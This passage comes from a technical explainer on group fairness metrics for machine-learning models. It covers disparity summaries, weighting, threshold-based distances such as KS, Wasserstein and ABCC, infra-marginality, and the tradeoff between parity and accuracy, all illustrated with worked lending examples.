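Tsang and Shehadeh also set out conditions that a fairness measure should meet. One is that moving some benefit from a better-off group to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, should never increase measured unfairness. All eight of their measures meet this condition, but some stay the same after certain transfers. Suppose a developer changes model A to move 0.02 from group 1 to group 2, which puts both at 0.90. The variance falls from 0.0035 to 0.0033 and the maximum disparity from 0.16 to 0.14. Total disparity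 stays at 0.20, because both groups remain above the average. If the developer instead equalized groups 2 and 3 in the same way, total disparity would fall to 0.18 and maximum disparity would stay at 0.16.

### The centre and the weights

So far, the centre has been the simple average of the group values, which gives a group of 50 people the same influence as a group of 50,000. The main alternative is the value for the whole population. Suppose groups 1 to 4 make up 70, 20, 5 and 5 percent of the people. Model A's overall accuracy is then

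0.70 × 0.92 + 0.20 × 0.88 + 0.05 × 0.84 + 0.05 × 0.76 = 0.90

For model A, the centre has moved from 0.85 to 0.90, and the four distances are now 0.02, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.14. Total disparity rises from 0.20 to 0.24, although no prediction has changed. For model B, the centre moves to 0.904 and total disparity stays at 0.32. The largest deviation is 0.14 for model A and 0.144 for model B, so model B no longer does better on this measure.

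The overall value is a practical centre because it is usually the utility figure that a developer reports anyway, and it doesn't depend on how finely an analyst divides the population. However, a large majority mostly determines it, so the majority's treatment becomes the standard and the majority's own distance from it is small almost by construction. The upper limit of KR/2 also no longer holds. If nearly everyone belongs to the best group and all the other groups are at the bottom, total disparity approaches (K − 1)R.

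Evaluations use both the simple average of the groups and the overall figure as centres, sometimes together. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) uses the simple average for both the variance of group losses and the largest deviation in selection rates. *HALF* (2025), an evaluation of language models, measures the standard deviation of group F1 scores around their average and the largest distance between a group's F1 score and the overall F1 score. *HALF*'s two figures are not directly comparable when group sizes differ.

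Comparing every group with every other one requires no centre. *Towards Fairness and Privacy* (2024) uses the sum, average and maximum of these pairwise differences. For model A, the six differences add up to 0.52 and average 0.087, compared with 0.64 and 0.107 for model B. The paper also lists comparing each group with everyone outside it and comparing all groups with an unprivileged one. It rejects the latter because it requires deciding in advance which group is unprivileged.

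An analyst can also weight the distances themselves. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) weights the between-group variance by each group's share of the population. Its method is for attributes such as skin tone, which have no natural categories, and searches for the grouping that maximizes this variance. With the shares above, the weighted variance is 0.0015 for model A and 0.0023 for model B, less than half the unweighted figures.

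Weighting each group's disparity by its size makes sense if the aim is to count how many people a disparity affects. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) explains that Kearns and colleagues also weighted subgroups this way because intersectional groups are often too small for reliable estimates. But the weights can hide the groups that an audit is meant to find. In model A, group 4's accuracy is 0.14 below the overall accuracy and group 1's is 0.02 above it. After weighting, these distances become 0.007 and 0.014, so the majority group now has the largest disparity.

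Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) let the auditor choose the weights in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*. Equal weights give every group the same protection, but an auditor could weight particular groups more heavily as a matter of policy. Such weights reflect a judgement about whose treatment matters most, so readers need to know them to interpret the result.

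### One badly served group among many

The number of groups affects some summaries even when the predictions stay the same. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.90 for one group and 0.70 for another. An analyst then divides the first group into nine subgroups, each with an accuracy of 0.90.

| | 2 groups | 10 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum disparity | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mean disparity | 0.10 | 0.036 |
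| Total disparity | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Between-group variance | 0.0100 | 0.0036 |

Mean disparity and variance fall because the badly served group is now one of ten instead of one of two. Total disparity rises because there are more distances to add up. So neither total nor mean disparity is suitable for comparing disparity across different groupings, for example by sex and by language. The size-weighted variance would stay the same here, and dividing a group further can never reduce it. The maximum disparity can't fall either, but it can rise if the subgroups differ, and estimates of it become less reliable as groups shrink.

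A single extreme group determines the maximum but may barely change the average. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance, lies between the two. According to *Quantile Risk Control* (2022), Williamson and Menon proposed it as a notion of fairness in 2019, defined as the worst average loss over subgroups of a given size. Monteiro Paes and colleagues apply it to the distances between group values and a weighted centre. The auditor picks a number α, with 0 ≤ α < 1, and CVaR is the average distance over the most distant groups that together hold a share 1 − α of the weight. At α = 0, this is the weighted mean disparity, and for a high enough α, it includes only the most distant group.

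| α (equal weights) | Groups averaged | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All four | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | Most distant two | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | Most distant one | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The models change places at α = 0.50, so the choice of α determines which of them looks fairer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that CVaR never exceeds the largest deviation. They also relate it to the weighted between-group variance:

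(1 − α) × CVaR² ≤ between-group variance

A small variance therefore guarantees a small CVaR unless α is close to 1. This helps with testing, because estimating the variance takes less data than estimating each group's value separately.

Advocates of the maximum often cite the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by how they treat the worst-off. Grazioso and colleagues use this argument to justify taking the largest pairwise difference. For models that choose among several categories, such as credit tiers, they also take the maximum across categories, so one badly distributed category is enough to produce a high figure. *Towards Fairness and Privacy* also compares minimizing the maximum difference to Rawls's view, and minimizing the sum of differences to utilitarianism.

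These parallels are loose, because a developer can close a gap by *levelling down*, making the better-off groups worse off without helping the others. If groups 1 to 3 in model A fell to 0.76, the maximum and the sum of the differences would both be zero, but a utilitarian would count the change only as a loss. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) describes Rawls's rule as assessing fairness by the utility of the worst-off group. Worst-group utility follows this rule directly and would stay at 0.76 in the levelled-down model. Bounded group loss, the criterion of Agarwal and colleagues, in effect limits the same quantity.

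However, worst-group utility depends only on the group with the lowest utility, so model A, model B and the levelled-down model all get the same score. *Fairness vs Performance* also mentions prioritarianism, the view that everyone counts but benefits to disadvantaged people count for more. If groups 3 and 4 count double, the weighted average accuracy is 0.833 for model A, 0.813 for model B and 0.76 for the levelled-down model. The double weight is arbitrary, but the levelled-down model would come last under any weights that give every group some weight.

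Another approach combines utility and disparity. One option in *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) is the average of the groups' risks plus a penalty for their deviations from that average. If risk means the error rate and the penalty is the mean disparity, model A gets 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 and model B gets 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24. This can be a sensible quantity for an algorithm to minimize, but it loses information when reported to a reader, since a model with an error rate of 0.20 in every group would get the same score as model A.

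### Relative measures and the 2025 sparsity proposal

As the earlier selection rates showed, two pairs of rates can have the same difference but different ratios. When every group's value shrinks in proportion, the ratios stay the same but the differences shrink. If each of model A's accuracies fell by half, the max-min ratio would stay at 1.21 but the maximum disparity would drop from 0.16 to 0.08. A much worse model would look fairer on any measure based on differences. Tsang and Shehadeh find no consensus on whether absolute or relative measures are preferable in general.

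Relative measures come in several forms. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (2024), a study of Twitter, subtracts the ratio of the smallest to the largest group value from 1, so that zero means equality. Model A would get 0.17. *HALF* averages the standard deviations for three attributes and then rescales the result by the mean and spread across all the models tested, so adding a model to the comparison can change the other models' scores.

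Sheng, Zhang and Diao (2025), in *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective*, propose one relative measure for both classifiers and regressors. In signal processing, a list of numbers is sparse if a few large entries make up most of its total. Sparsity is highest when only one entry is nonzero and lowest when all entries are equal. They observe that many fairness measures compute a value for each group and then take the maximum difference between any two groups. They keep the group values but replace the maximum difference with a measure of sparsity, so more sparsity means less fairness.

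They consider two candidates. The Gini index, familiar from statistics on income, adds the differences between all pairs and divides by the total of the values:

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ abs(uᵢ − uⱼ) / (2K × Σ uₖ)

The PQ index compares two ways of measuring the overall size of a list. In the version that Sheng and colleagues use for their main results, it is

PQ = 1 − (average of the values) / (square root of the average squared value)

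The average squared value equals ū² plus the variance, which leads to

PQ = 1 − 1/√(1 + variance/ū²)

The PQ index therefore depends only on the ratio of the between-group variance to the squared average. Generalized entropy with α = 2 also depends only on this ratio, and the two always rank models in the same order. The PQ index is 0.0024 for model A and 0.0045 for model B, the same as the entropy to four decimals. The Gini index is 0.038 for A and 0.048 for B.

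Sheng and colleagues prove that the PQ index never exceeds the Gini index. They also derive bounds relating these two indices and the maximum difference when the overall size of the values is fixed. They favor their proposal because it takes every group into account and does not depend on units, so its value is the same whether incomes are in dollars or thousands of dollars. Duplicating the whole set of groups also leaves it unchanged.

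However, the PQ index can change when the analyst uses error rates instead of accuracies, just as the ratio of selection rates changed when the analyst counted refusals instead. Suppose one model has accuracies of 0.95 and 0.91 for two groups, and another has accuracies of 0.70 and 0.64. The first model is better for both groups and has the smaller gap, and its PQ index is also lower, at 0.0002 against 0.0010. When computed from error rates, the index is 0.038 for the first model and 0.004 for the second. The ranking reverses because dividing by a small average error inflates the index for the more accurate model.

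Negative or very small values also cause problems, for instance when the group value is a log-likelihood. Sheng and colleagues deal with this by replacing each value u with eᵘ. Adding a constant to every u then multiplies every entry by the same factor, which leaves the index unchanged. But the transformed index depends on the units of u, so it loses the independence from units that was part of the original's appeal.

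The index can also be low when one group is badly served. Sheng and colleagues ran simulations that added groups while keeping the difference between the most extreme groups fixed. For an ordinary model, the maximum difference stayed level and the PQ index fell, because the added groups lay between the extremes. Methods for reducing disparity sometimes balanced most groups but failed for a few, and these failures strongly affected the maximum difference but hardly changed the index. Sheng and colleagues consider this stability an advantage, and it does help when an extreme value comes from a group with very little data. But if 49 groups have an accuracy of 0.90 and one has 0.70, the PQ index is 0.0005, about a fifth of model A's, even though the maximum disparity is larger. Sheng and colleagues also warn that optimizing for sparsity may neglect small or marginalized subgroups.

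### From individual losses to group gaps

The summaries above require knowing who belongs to which group, but VFair doesn't need this information during training. Wang and colleagues reason that if every person had the same loss, the average loss would be the same in any group, however it was defined. They therefore train models to reduce the spread of individual losses, and they report VAR as a proxy for disparities between groups that they cannot test.

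The *law of total variance* shows how much this proxy reveals. Let pₖ be the share of people in group k, rₖ their average loss, vₖ the variance of losses within the group, and r̄ the average loss overall. The variance V of all individual losses is then

V = Σ pₖ(rₖ − r̄)² + Σ pₖvₖ

The first sum is the size-weighted between-group variance and the second is the average variance within groups. Neither can be negative, so the between-group variance is at most V. A limit on the gap between any two groups i and j follows in three steps:

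1. Write dᵢ and dⱼ for the distances of the two groups' average losses from r̄. The first sum contains pᵢdᵢ² + pⱼdⱼ², so this quantity is at most V.
2. The gap between the groups is at most dᵢ + dⱼ.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, dᵢ + dⱼ is at most the square root of (pᵢdᵢ² + pⱼdⱼ²) × (1/pᵢ + 1/pⱼ).

Together, these give

gap ≤ √(V × (1/pᵢ + 1/pⱼ))

If two groups each contain half of the people, the gap between them is at most 2√V. The limit is 4.6√V for groups with shares of 70% and 5%, and 14√V for two groups of 1% each. The limit is loosest for small groups, which are often of most concern.

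Model A shows how loose the limit can be. Suppose each wrong decision has a loss of 1 and each correct one a loss of 0. With the group shares used earlier, the overall error rate is 0.10, so V is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. The limit for groups 1 and 4 is then 1.39, which is useless because error rates cannot differ by more than 1. The actual gap is 0.16. Less than 2% of the variance is between groups, and the rest arises because some people in each group get correct decisions and others do not. With 0/1 losses, V depends only on the overall error rate, so it adds no information about groups. VFair works with continuous losses, such as squared errors, where two models with the same average loss can have very different variances.

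Wang and colleagues prove a similar limit, in which the gap is at most a constant times √V, but they acknowledge that it is not very tight. In their proof, the constant for N people is N√(N(N − 1)/2), or about 70 million for a dataset of 10,000. The constant in the limit above is much smaller, even in the extreme case where each group contains one person. Both shares are then 1/N and the constant is √(2N), or about 141 for the same dataset.

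Generalized entropy computed over individuals splits similarly into a between-group part and a within-group part. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) describes the first as a measure of group fairness and the second as a measure of individual fairness. With α = 2, the split is the law of total variance with every term divided by 2r̄².

A low V can also come from a useless model. If outcomes are 0 or 1 and a regressor predicts 0.5 for everyone, every squared error is 0.25, so V and the gap between any two groups are zero. Wang and colleagues rule out such models by minimizing the spread of losses only among models whose average loss stays below a set limit.

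## How the decision threshold changes measured disparity

Suppose that scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both groups, with a mean of 0 in group A and −0.5 in group B. At a threshold t, the selection rate is 1 − Φ(t) in group A and 1 − Φ(t + 0.5) in group B, where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t.

| Threshold | Selected in A | Selected in B | Difference | Ratio | Ratio of refusal rates |
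|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.841 | 0.691 | 0.150 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.309 | 0.191 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.067 | 0.092 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.27 | 0.98 |

As the threshold rises from 0, the difference in selection rates shrinks, but the ratio falls further below 1. A lender that raised its threshold from 0 to 2 could truthfully report that it had cut the difference by 91%, even though members of group B had gone from being 62% as likely as members of group A to get a loan to 27% as likely. Of the thresholds compared, only −1 passes the four-fifths rule. The lender passes at any threshold below about −0.88, where it approves at least 81% of group A.

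The difference in selection rates must shrink at high thresholds because it can't exceed the higher of the two rates, which is 0.023 at a threshold of 2. At very low thresholds, it can't exceed the higher refusal rate. The selection, true positive and false positive rates are all 1 in every group if the lender approves everybody and all 0 if it approves nobody, so every gap in selection or error rates disappears at both extremes.

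Other measures behave differently at the extremes. In the example, the ratio of selection rates falls to 0.17 at a threshold of 3 and keeps falling until the lender approves nobody. When the lender approves everybody, each group's precision and accuracy equal its base rate, so the gaps in both measures equal the difference in base rates.

### The largest gap and the total area

A *threshold curve* plots the gap at every possible threshold. In the example, it rises from zero, peaks and returns to zero as the threshold increases. The gap grows as long as a slight increase in the threshold excludes a larger share of group B than of group A. It peaks where the two densities are equal, at −0.25, halfway between the means. The gap there is Φ(0.25) − Φ(−0.25) = 0.197.

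Statisticians call the height of the peak the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance* (KS distance). If F(t) is the share of a group that scores t or less, then

KS = max over t of abs(F_A(t) − F_B(t))

If the KS distance is 0.197, no threshold produces a gap in selection rates larger than 0.197. In *Metrizing Fairness*, Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022) define group fairness as a gap of at most ε at every threshold. Their definition also covers equal opportunity and equalized odds.

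The area under the threshold curve is the *Wasserstein-1 distance*, usually defined as the smallest average distance that one group's scores would have to move to reproduce the other group's distribution. The argument that this equals the area starts by pairing each member of group A, who has score x, with a member of group B, who has score y.

1. The distance abs(x − y) is the length of the range of thresholds that separate the pair, meaning that one of the two is selected and the other is not.
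2. The average distance over all pairs is therefore the share of pairs that a threshold separates, integrated over all thresholds.
3. At any threshold t, this share is at least abs(F_A(t) − F_B(t)). If 50% of group A and 31% of group B score above t, for example, then at least 19% of the pairs must have only their group A member above it.
4. Pairing people by rank, the highest scorer with the highest scorer and so on down, reaches this minimum at every threshold at once.

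The smallest possible average distance is therefore

W₁ = ∫ abs(F_A(t) − F_B(t)) dt

In the normal example, the scores of people with equal rank in the two groups always differ by 0.5, so the Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.5, as is the difference between the group means. The two measures are equal whenever one group has the higher selection rate at every threshold, because that group then has the higher score in every pair of equally ranked people. If the groups' threshold curves cross, each group has the higher score in some pairs. These opposing differences offset each other in the difference between the means but not in the Wasserstein distance.

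### Equal means with unequal distributions

Many papers measure demographic parity by the difference in mean scores. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses an example of eleven predictions to show how this can fail. In one group, four people get 0.4 and one gets 0.9. In the other, six people all get 0.5. Both means are 0.5, so the difference is zero. But at a threshold of 0.45, a decision maker would select one person in five from the first group and everyone from the second.

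Han and colleagues propose the *area between cumulative curves* (ABCC), which is the Wasserstein-1 distance for scores between 0 and 1. Because the thresholds cover a range of length 1, ABCC is also the average selection gap over all thresholds. In the eleven predictions, the gap is 0.8 for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.5 and 0.2 in the other direction between 0.5 and 0.9. ABCC is therefore 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.16. In general, for scores between 0 and 1,

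difference in means ≤ ABCC ≤ KS distance

since averaging can cancel gaps of opposite sign, and an average can't exceed the maximum. Here the three figures are 0, 0.16 and 0.8.

The same thing happens with real data, particularly when developers train a model to reduce the difference in means. Han and colleagues used a census dataset of about 3.2 million people to predict employment, with men and women as the groups. They compared ordinary training with two alternatives. One adds a penalty for the difference in mean scores, and the other, adversarial training, penalizes the model when a second network can guess a person's group from the score. The figures are in percentage points:

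| | Ordinary training | Penalty on means | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 6.73 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| Difference in selection rates | 5.49 | 1.02 | 1.15 |
| ABCC | 7.12 | 3.30 | 0.97 |

The penalty removed 94% of the difference in means but only 54% of the area. It looks like the fairest method by the first two measures, but adversarial training, which was less accurate, looks fairer by ABCC. On Adult, an older census dataset for predicting high incomes, the penalty reduced the difference in means between men and women from 25.93 to 1.30 points, but their selection rates still differed by 15.58 points.

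The distributional measure, ABCC, sometimes adds no information beyond the difference in mean predictions. When Han and colleagues predicted income from newer census data, both measures gave a gap of 7.97 points between men and women under ordinary training. The two can be equal only if the same group has the higher selection rate at practically every threshold.

ABCC also depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose a developer moves every score nine tenths of the way towards 0.5, so that 0.9 becomes 0.54. ABCC falls to a tenth of its previous value, yet a university that admits the top 20% of applicants would admit the same people. The KS distance stays the same, because each old threshold has an equivalent new one. Han and colleagues' criteria for a good measure include that such changes should not affect it. They prove this for a second measure, the area between the two density curves,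 but not for ABCC. Estimating the second measure requires choosing how much to smooth the data, and the estimates converge more slowly than those of ABCC as the sample grows.

An average over thresholds can also hide a large gap in a narrow range. Jin, Li and Feng (2024), in *On the Maximal Local Disparity of Fairness-Aware Classifiers*, therefore propose MCDP, a measure that in its basic form is the KS distance. They compared their own method on Adult with FairMixup, an existing method for training fairer models. In one pair of models, FairMixup had a lower ABCC (0.066 against 0.072) but a larger maximum gap (0.240 against 0.136). A bank that set its threshold where FairMixup's gap was largest would have had a much smaller gap with the other model, despite that model's higher ABCC.

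Jin and colleagues also report a figure they describe as the difference in mean predictions. For ordinary training on photographs of celebrities, this figure is 0.543 and ABCC is 0.372, but a difference in means cannot exceed ABCC. The figure is probably the selection gap at a single threshold. If so, the results on Adult show how testing only one threshold can understate disparity. FairMixup had the smallest figure of seven methods, at 0.039, but its largest gap over all thresholds averaged 0.249.

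The maximum has the opposite weakness, since a cluster of nearly identical scores can create a large gap that disappears with a tiny change in the threshold. Jin and colleagues found such a cluster around 0.02 in data on bank customers. Their full measure, MCDP(ε), replaces the gap at each score with the smallest gap within a distance ε of it, and then takes the maximum. A gap counts in full only if it persists over a range about 2ε wide. In the eleven predictions above, MCDP is 0.8 at ε = 0.04 but drops to 0.2 at ε = 0.1, because the large gap covers a range of only 0.1. The choice of ε can change which model looks fairer, as it did on Adult, where several methods changed rank between ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.1.

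All of these measures miss a disparity that disappears when an analyst pools different kinds of applicants. In *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024) describe a lender that approves 50% of men and 50% of women. At each of three income levels, it approves men 20 percentage points more often, and the overall rates match only because the women have higher incomes. They compute a Wasserstein distance at each income level and then combine the results. For yes-or-no decisions, this distance is the gap in approval rates, so a weighted average over the three levels gives 0.20. Someone still has to decide that income is a legitimate reason for different treatment.

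### Regressors whose predictions become decisions later

A regressor has no threshold of its own, but its users often add one. For example, a hospital may predict how ill patients will become and then closely monitor those above a certain level. The distances above apply to predictions on any scale, though the Wasserstein distance is then in the same units as the prediction. For the earlier model that predicts $3,000 for everyone in one group, and $1,000 for half of the other group and $5,000 for the rest, the difference in means is zero, the KS distance is 0.5 and the Wasserstein distance is $2,000.

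Whether a model meets a fixed limit on the area under the threshold curve can depend on how its predictions are scaled. Holistic AI's *Regression*, the documentation of a fairness software library, calls values below 0.1 acceptable for the largest gap over all thresholds and values below 0.075 acceptable for the area. It integrates the area from 0 to 1, so predictions in dollars need rescaling first. If $0 to $5,000 becomes 0 to 1, the area in this example is 0.4, which is above the limit. If the scale runs to $100,000 because the lender also makes larger loans, the area for the same two groups is 0.02, which is below the limit. The largest gap is 0.5 on both scales.

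The library can also set the threshold at a quantile, by default the 80th percentile of the predictions, and compare selection rates there. If groups A and B in the normal example are equally large, selecting the top 20% overall means selecting 27% of group A and 13% of group B. The ratio is 0.49, below the library's acceptable range of 0.8 to 1.2. A quantile is a natural choice when the number of places is fixed, as in a housing programme, because the number selected stays the same even if the scores drift.

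### Which thresholds should count?

A measure that covers all thresholds is useful when nobody knows how others will use a score. Han and colleagues give the example of college admissions, where the threshold has to change each year with the number of places and applicants. They also mention doctors who lower the threshold for a diagnosis when a patient has a family history of the disease. A developer who tests only one threshold learns little about the gap between groups at another. In Han and colleagues' small example, one group has scores of 0.35 and 0.55 and the other has scores of 0.45 and 0.65. The selection rates are equal at a threshold of 0.5 but differ by 0.5 at a threshold of 0.6 (the paper gives 0.67, which doesn't fit its data).

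However, a lender may never use most of the possible thresholds. In the normal example, the part of the threshold curve above 1 has an area of 0.054. If the lender always sets its threshold above 1, 89% of the Wasserstein distance comes from decisions it will never make, and reducing the distance could leave its applicants no better off. The gap at the lender's actual threshold describes the decisions people receive, which a rejected applicant or a court would also want to know about.

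The choice of measure also depends on how scores affect people. Rychener and colleagues show that a class of distances between distributions can be interpreted as gaps in expected decision utility. The KS distance suits benefits that depend on passing a threshold, such as getting a loan. The Wasserstein distance suits benefits that change gradually with the score, such as a lower interest rate. A lender that uses one score for both purposes has reason to report both distances along with the gap at its threshold. If it has a realistic range of future thresholds, the threshold curve over that range is more informative than any single number.

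### Unequal error rates from accurate scores

So far, a gap has counted as a disparity whatever its cause. But unequal error rates can arise even if a lender knows every applicant's exact chance of repaying and applies the same threshold to everyone. Suppose it approves anyone with a chance of at least 0.5, and that two groups of 100 applicants look like this:

| Chance of repaying | Group D | Group E | Decision |
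|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 20 | Approve |
| 0.6 | 20 | 20 | Approve |
| 0.3 | 20 | 60 | Refuse |

In group D, 72 people would repay on average, and the lender approves 66 of them, a true positive rate of 0.92. In group E, 48 would repay and the lender approves 30 of them, a rate of 0.63. The false positive rate is 0.50 in group D and 0.19 in group E, and precision is 0.83 in group D and 0.75 in group E. All three measures differ because more of group D is far above the threshold, even though the lender makes the same decision for any two people with the same chance of repaying.

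This problem is called *infra-marginality*, after the people who are well inside the threshold rather than at the margin. They affect the average but don't reveal where the threshold is. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) studied the problem in tests that compare the success rates of decisions, such as the share of approved borrowers who repay. Using data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, they found that such tests can mislead in practice, and they developed an alternative that estimates each group's threshold and risk distribution together.

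Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, extend the argument to error rates in general. They argue that when risk is distributed differently in two groups, even accurate scores are expected to produce a gap in error rates, so the gap is poor evidence of discrimination. They often prefer to estimate risk as accurately as possible and then treat equally risky people alike. Accurate estimates may require using group membership. For example, women are less likely to commit a future violent crime than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that ignores sex overstates the risk for women.

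Equalizing the error rates can lead to more defaults. To raise group E's true positive rate to 0.92, the lender would have to approve about 47 of the group's 60 people with a 0.3 chance of repaying, and about 33 of those 47 would default. It would still refuse everyone in group D with the same chance. A default can also hurt the borrower, so the extra loans might not benefit group E.

Measures that cover all thresholds can also show a disparity when the scores are perfect, as the lender's are in this example. The KS distance between the groups is 0.40 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.24, and both reflect real differences in the chance of repaying.

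One way around infra-marginality is to compare outcomes at the threshold. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) calls a classifier fair in its marginal outcomes if people who score exactly at the threshold have the same average outcome in every group. The lender above meets a version of this condition, because the least creditworthy people it approves have a 0.6 chance of repaying in both groups. Few people score exactly at a threshold, so the comparison usually relies on a model of how outcomes vary with the score. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) instead measures how far a classifier's decisions depart from those that a single threshold on the true probabilities would produce, but nobody observes those probabilities.

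### Replies to the infra-marginality argument

The argument depends on accurate scores, and a single threshold guarantees little without them. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a bank could discriminate by basing its scores on neighbourhoods and ignoring individual incomes and credit histories. Suppose the lender above similarly gives everyone in group E the group's average chance of repaying, 0.48, as a score. The score is still calibrated, since 48% of the people who receive it repay. But the lender now refuses the whole group, including the 40 people it would have approved with better information.

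The recorded outcome may also be biased. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of minor drug crimes, for which police arrest black and white offenders at different rates. A model that predicts arrests will then overstate the risk that black defendants will offend, and applying one threshold to all defendants will carry this error into the decisions. They suggest predicting outcomes that are less prone to the problem, such as arrests for violent offences, but say there is no easy solution.

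Rychener and colleagues show that enforcing demographic parity can improve accuracy in such a case. In their example, half of each group has a 0.7 chance of true success and the other half has a 0.3 chance. The records are correct for the first group but show a 0.4 chance for everyone in the second. The most accurate classifier for these records selects the stronger half of the first group and nobody from the second.

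| | Error on the records | Error on true success |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate on the records | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Most accurate with equal selection rates | 0.40 | 0.30 |

When selection rates must be equal, the best classifier selects the stronger half of each group. It looks worse on the available data but makes fewer real mistakes. This result assumes that true success has the same relation to the other features in both groups. If that assumption is wrong, enforcing parity can make predictions worse. The biased records can't show whether the assumption holds.

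Another objection concerns the consequences of decisions. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different standards for different groups may be justified if, for instance, lending affects the long-term distribution of wealth or a diverse student body benefits all students. Even when a gap in error rates is not evidence of discrimination, one group still bears a heavier burden. In the example with perfect scores, 38% of the people in group E who would have repaid don't get a loan, compared with 8% in group D. Infra-marginality explains this difference, but it doesn't determine whether the lender or a government should address it.

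### Parity only at selected thresholds

Two papers from 2026 enforce demographic parity for regressors only where decisions are likely to happen. One of them, *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri, 2026), requires equal distributions only above a chosen threshold α and measures violations with a KS distance restricted to thresholds of α or higher. In the normal example, the KS distance is 0.197 over all thresholds but 0.092 over thresholds of 1 and above.

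The method adjusts an existing model's predictions so that a chosen share p of each group ends up at or below α. It ranks people within their own group. The bottom share p keep their predictions, except that the method lowers any of these above α to α. Everyone else gets the average of the groups' predictions at the same rank, weighted by group size, or a value just above α if that average is lower.

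Suppose groups A and B are equally large, α is 1 and the lender wants to approve the same 11.3% of applicants overall as before. The method then in effect applies a threshold of 1.21 to the original scores in group A and 0.71 in group B. Someone in group A with a score of 1.1 loses a loan, and someone in group B with a score of 0.8 gains one. If the original scores are equally accurate in both groups, the method treats equally risky people unequally, which Corbett-Davies and Goel criticize. If group B's scores are too low because of biased records, the different thresholds may correct for that.

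Le Nhat and colleagues tested the method on data about law students' grades, crime rates and Californian house prices. As they lowered α, which constrained more of the range, the overall KS distance fell and the mean squared error rose. Adjusting α therefore moves the model between no constraint and full demographic parity.

Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, enforce parity at a few separate points instead. For example, a user might require that 25%, 50% and 75% of each group fall below three given scores, respectively. They note that pay-gap reporting rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom already focus on medians and quartiles, and that US lending audits often compare approval rates at the thresholds lenders use. Like the other method, theirs requires each person's group as an input at prediction time,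 which may be impossible or illegal in some settings.

Matching a few points guarantees little about the rest. Between two neighbouring quartiles, each group's cumulative share must lie between the same two values, such as 0.25 and 0.50, so the groups can still differ by up to 0.25. That is more than the largest gap in the normal example before any correction, which was 0.197. Charpentier and colleagues warn that badly chosen points can hide disparities elsewhere, and they recommend publishing the points and testing alternatives. Enforcing parity only in the tail has a similar limitation. After the adjustment above 1, groups A and B have equal selection rates at every threshold from 1 upwards, but if the lender later lowers its threshold to 0, the gap is 0.191, the same as before the adjustment.

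## What theory says about disparity and utility

Zero disparity is possible at any error rate. The levelled-down model from earlier, with an accuracy of 0.76 in every group, has zero disparity, and so does a model with an accuracy of 0.99 in every group. If a developer took a perfect classifier and reversed each of its decisions at random with probability c, every group would have an expected error rate of c, whatever its base rate.

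### Equal errors from a useless model

A regressor that predicts 0.5 for everyone equalizes errors without using any information about people. Improving such a model can increase its disparity. This happens, for example, if 80% of group A and 50% of group B would repay a loan and the developer replaces the 0.5 with each group's base rate.

| Prediction | Error in A | Error in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
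| 0.5 for everyone | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| The group's base rate | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| The true outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Predicting the base rate is better than predicting uniformly for group A and no worse for group B, but it creates a gap of 0.09. Judged by the gap alone, the uniform and perfect predictors are tied, and both rank ahead of the base-rate predictor.

Checking for Pareto dominance doesn't fully solve the problem. The perfect predictor dominates the uniform one, but it may not be achievable. If the inputs contain no information about who in group B will repay, no model can get that group's error below 0.25. A zero gap then requires an error of at least 0.25 in group A too, so the uniform predictor is Pareto-optimal even though it ignores everything the lender knows about group A.

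### When demographic parity costs accuracy

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) calculates how much error demographic parity forces on a classifier when base rates differ between groups. Let p be a group's base rate, s its selection rate and err its error rate.

1. A false positive adds one approval and a false negative removes one, so the selection rate can differ from the base rate by at most the error rate: abs(s − p) ≤ err.
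2. By the triangle inequality, abs(p_A − p_B) ≤ abs(p_A − s_A) + abs(s_A − s_B) + abs(s_B − p_B).
3. Under demographic parity the middle term is zero, and by step 1 the other two are at most err_A and err_B.

Therefore

err_A + err_B ≥ abs(p_A − p_B)

If the lender selects both groups at the same rate, at least one group must have an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates. If the lender allows a gap g in selection rates, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least abs(p_A − p_B) − g. The journal version, Zhao and Gordon (2022), also covers classifiers that are only approximately fair.

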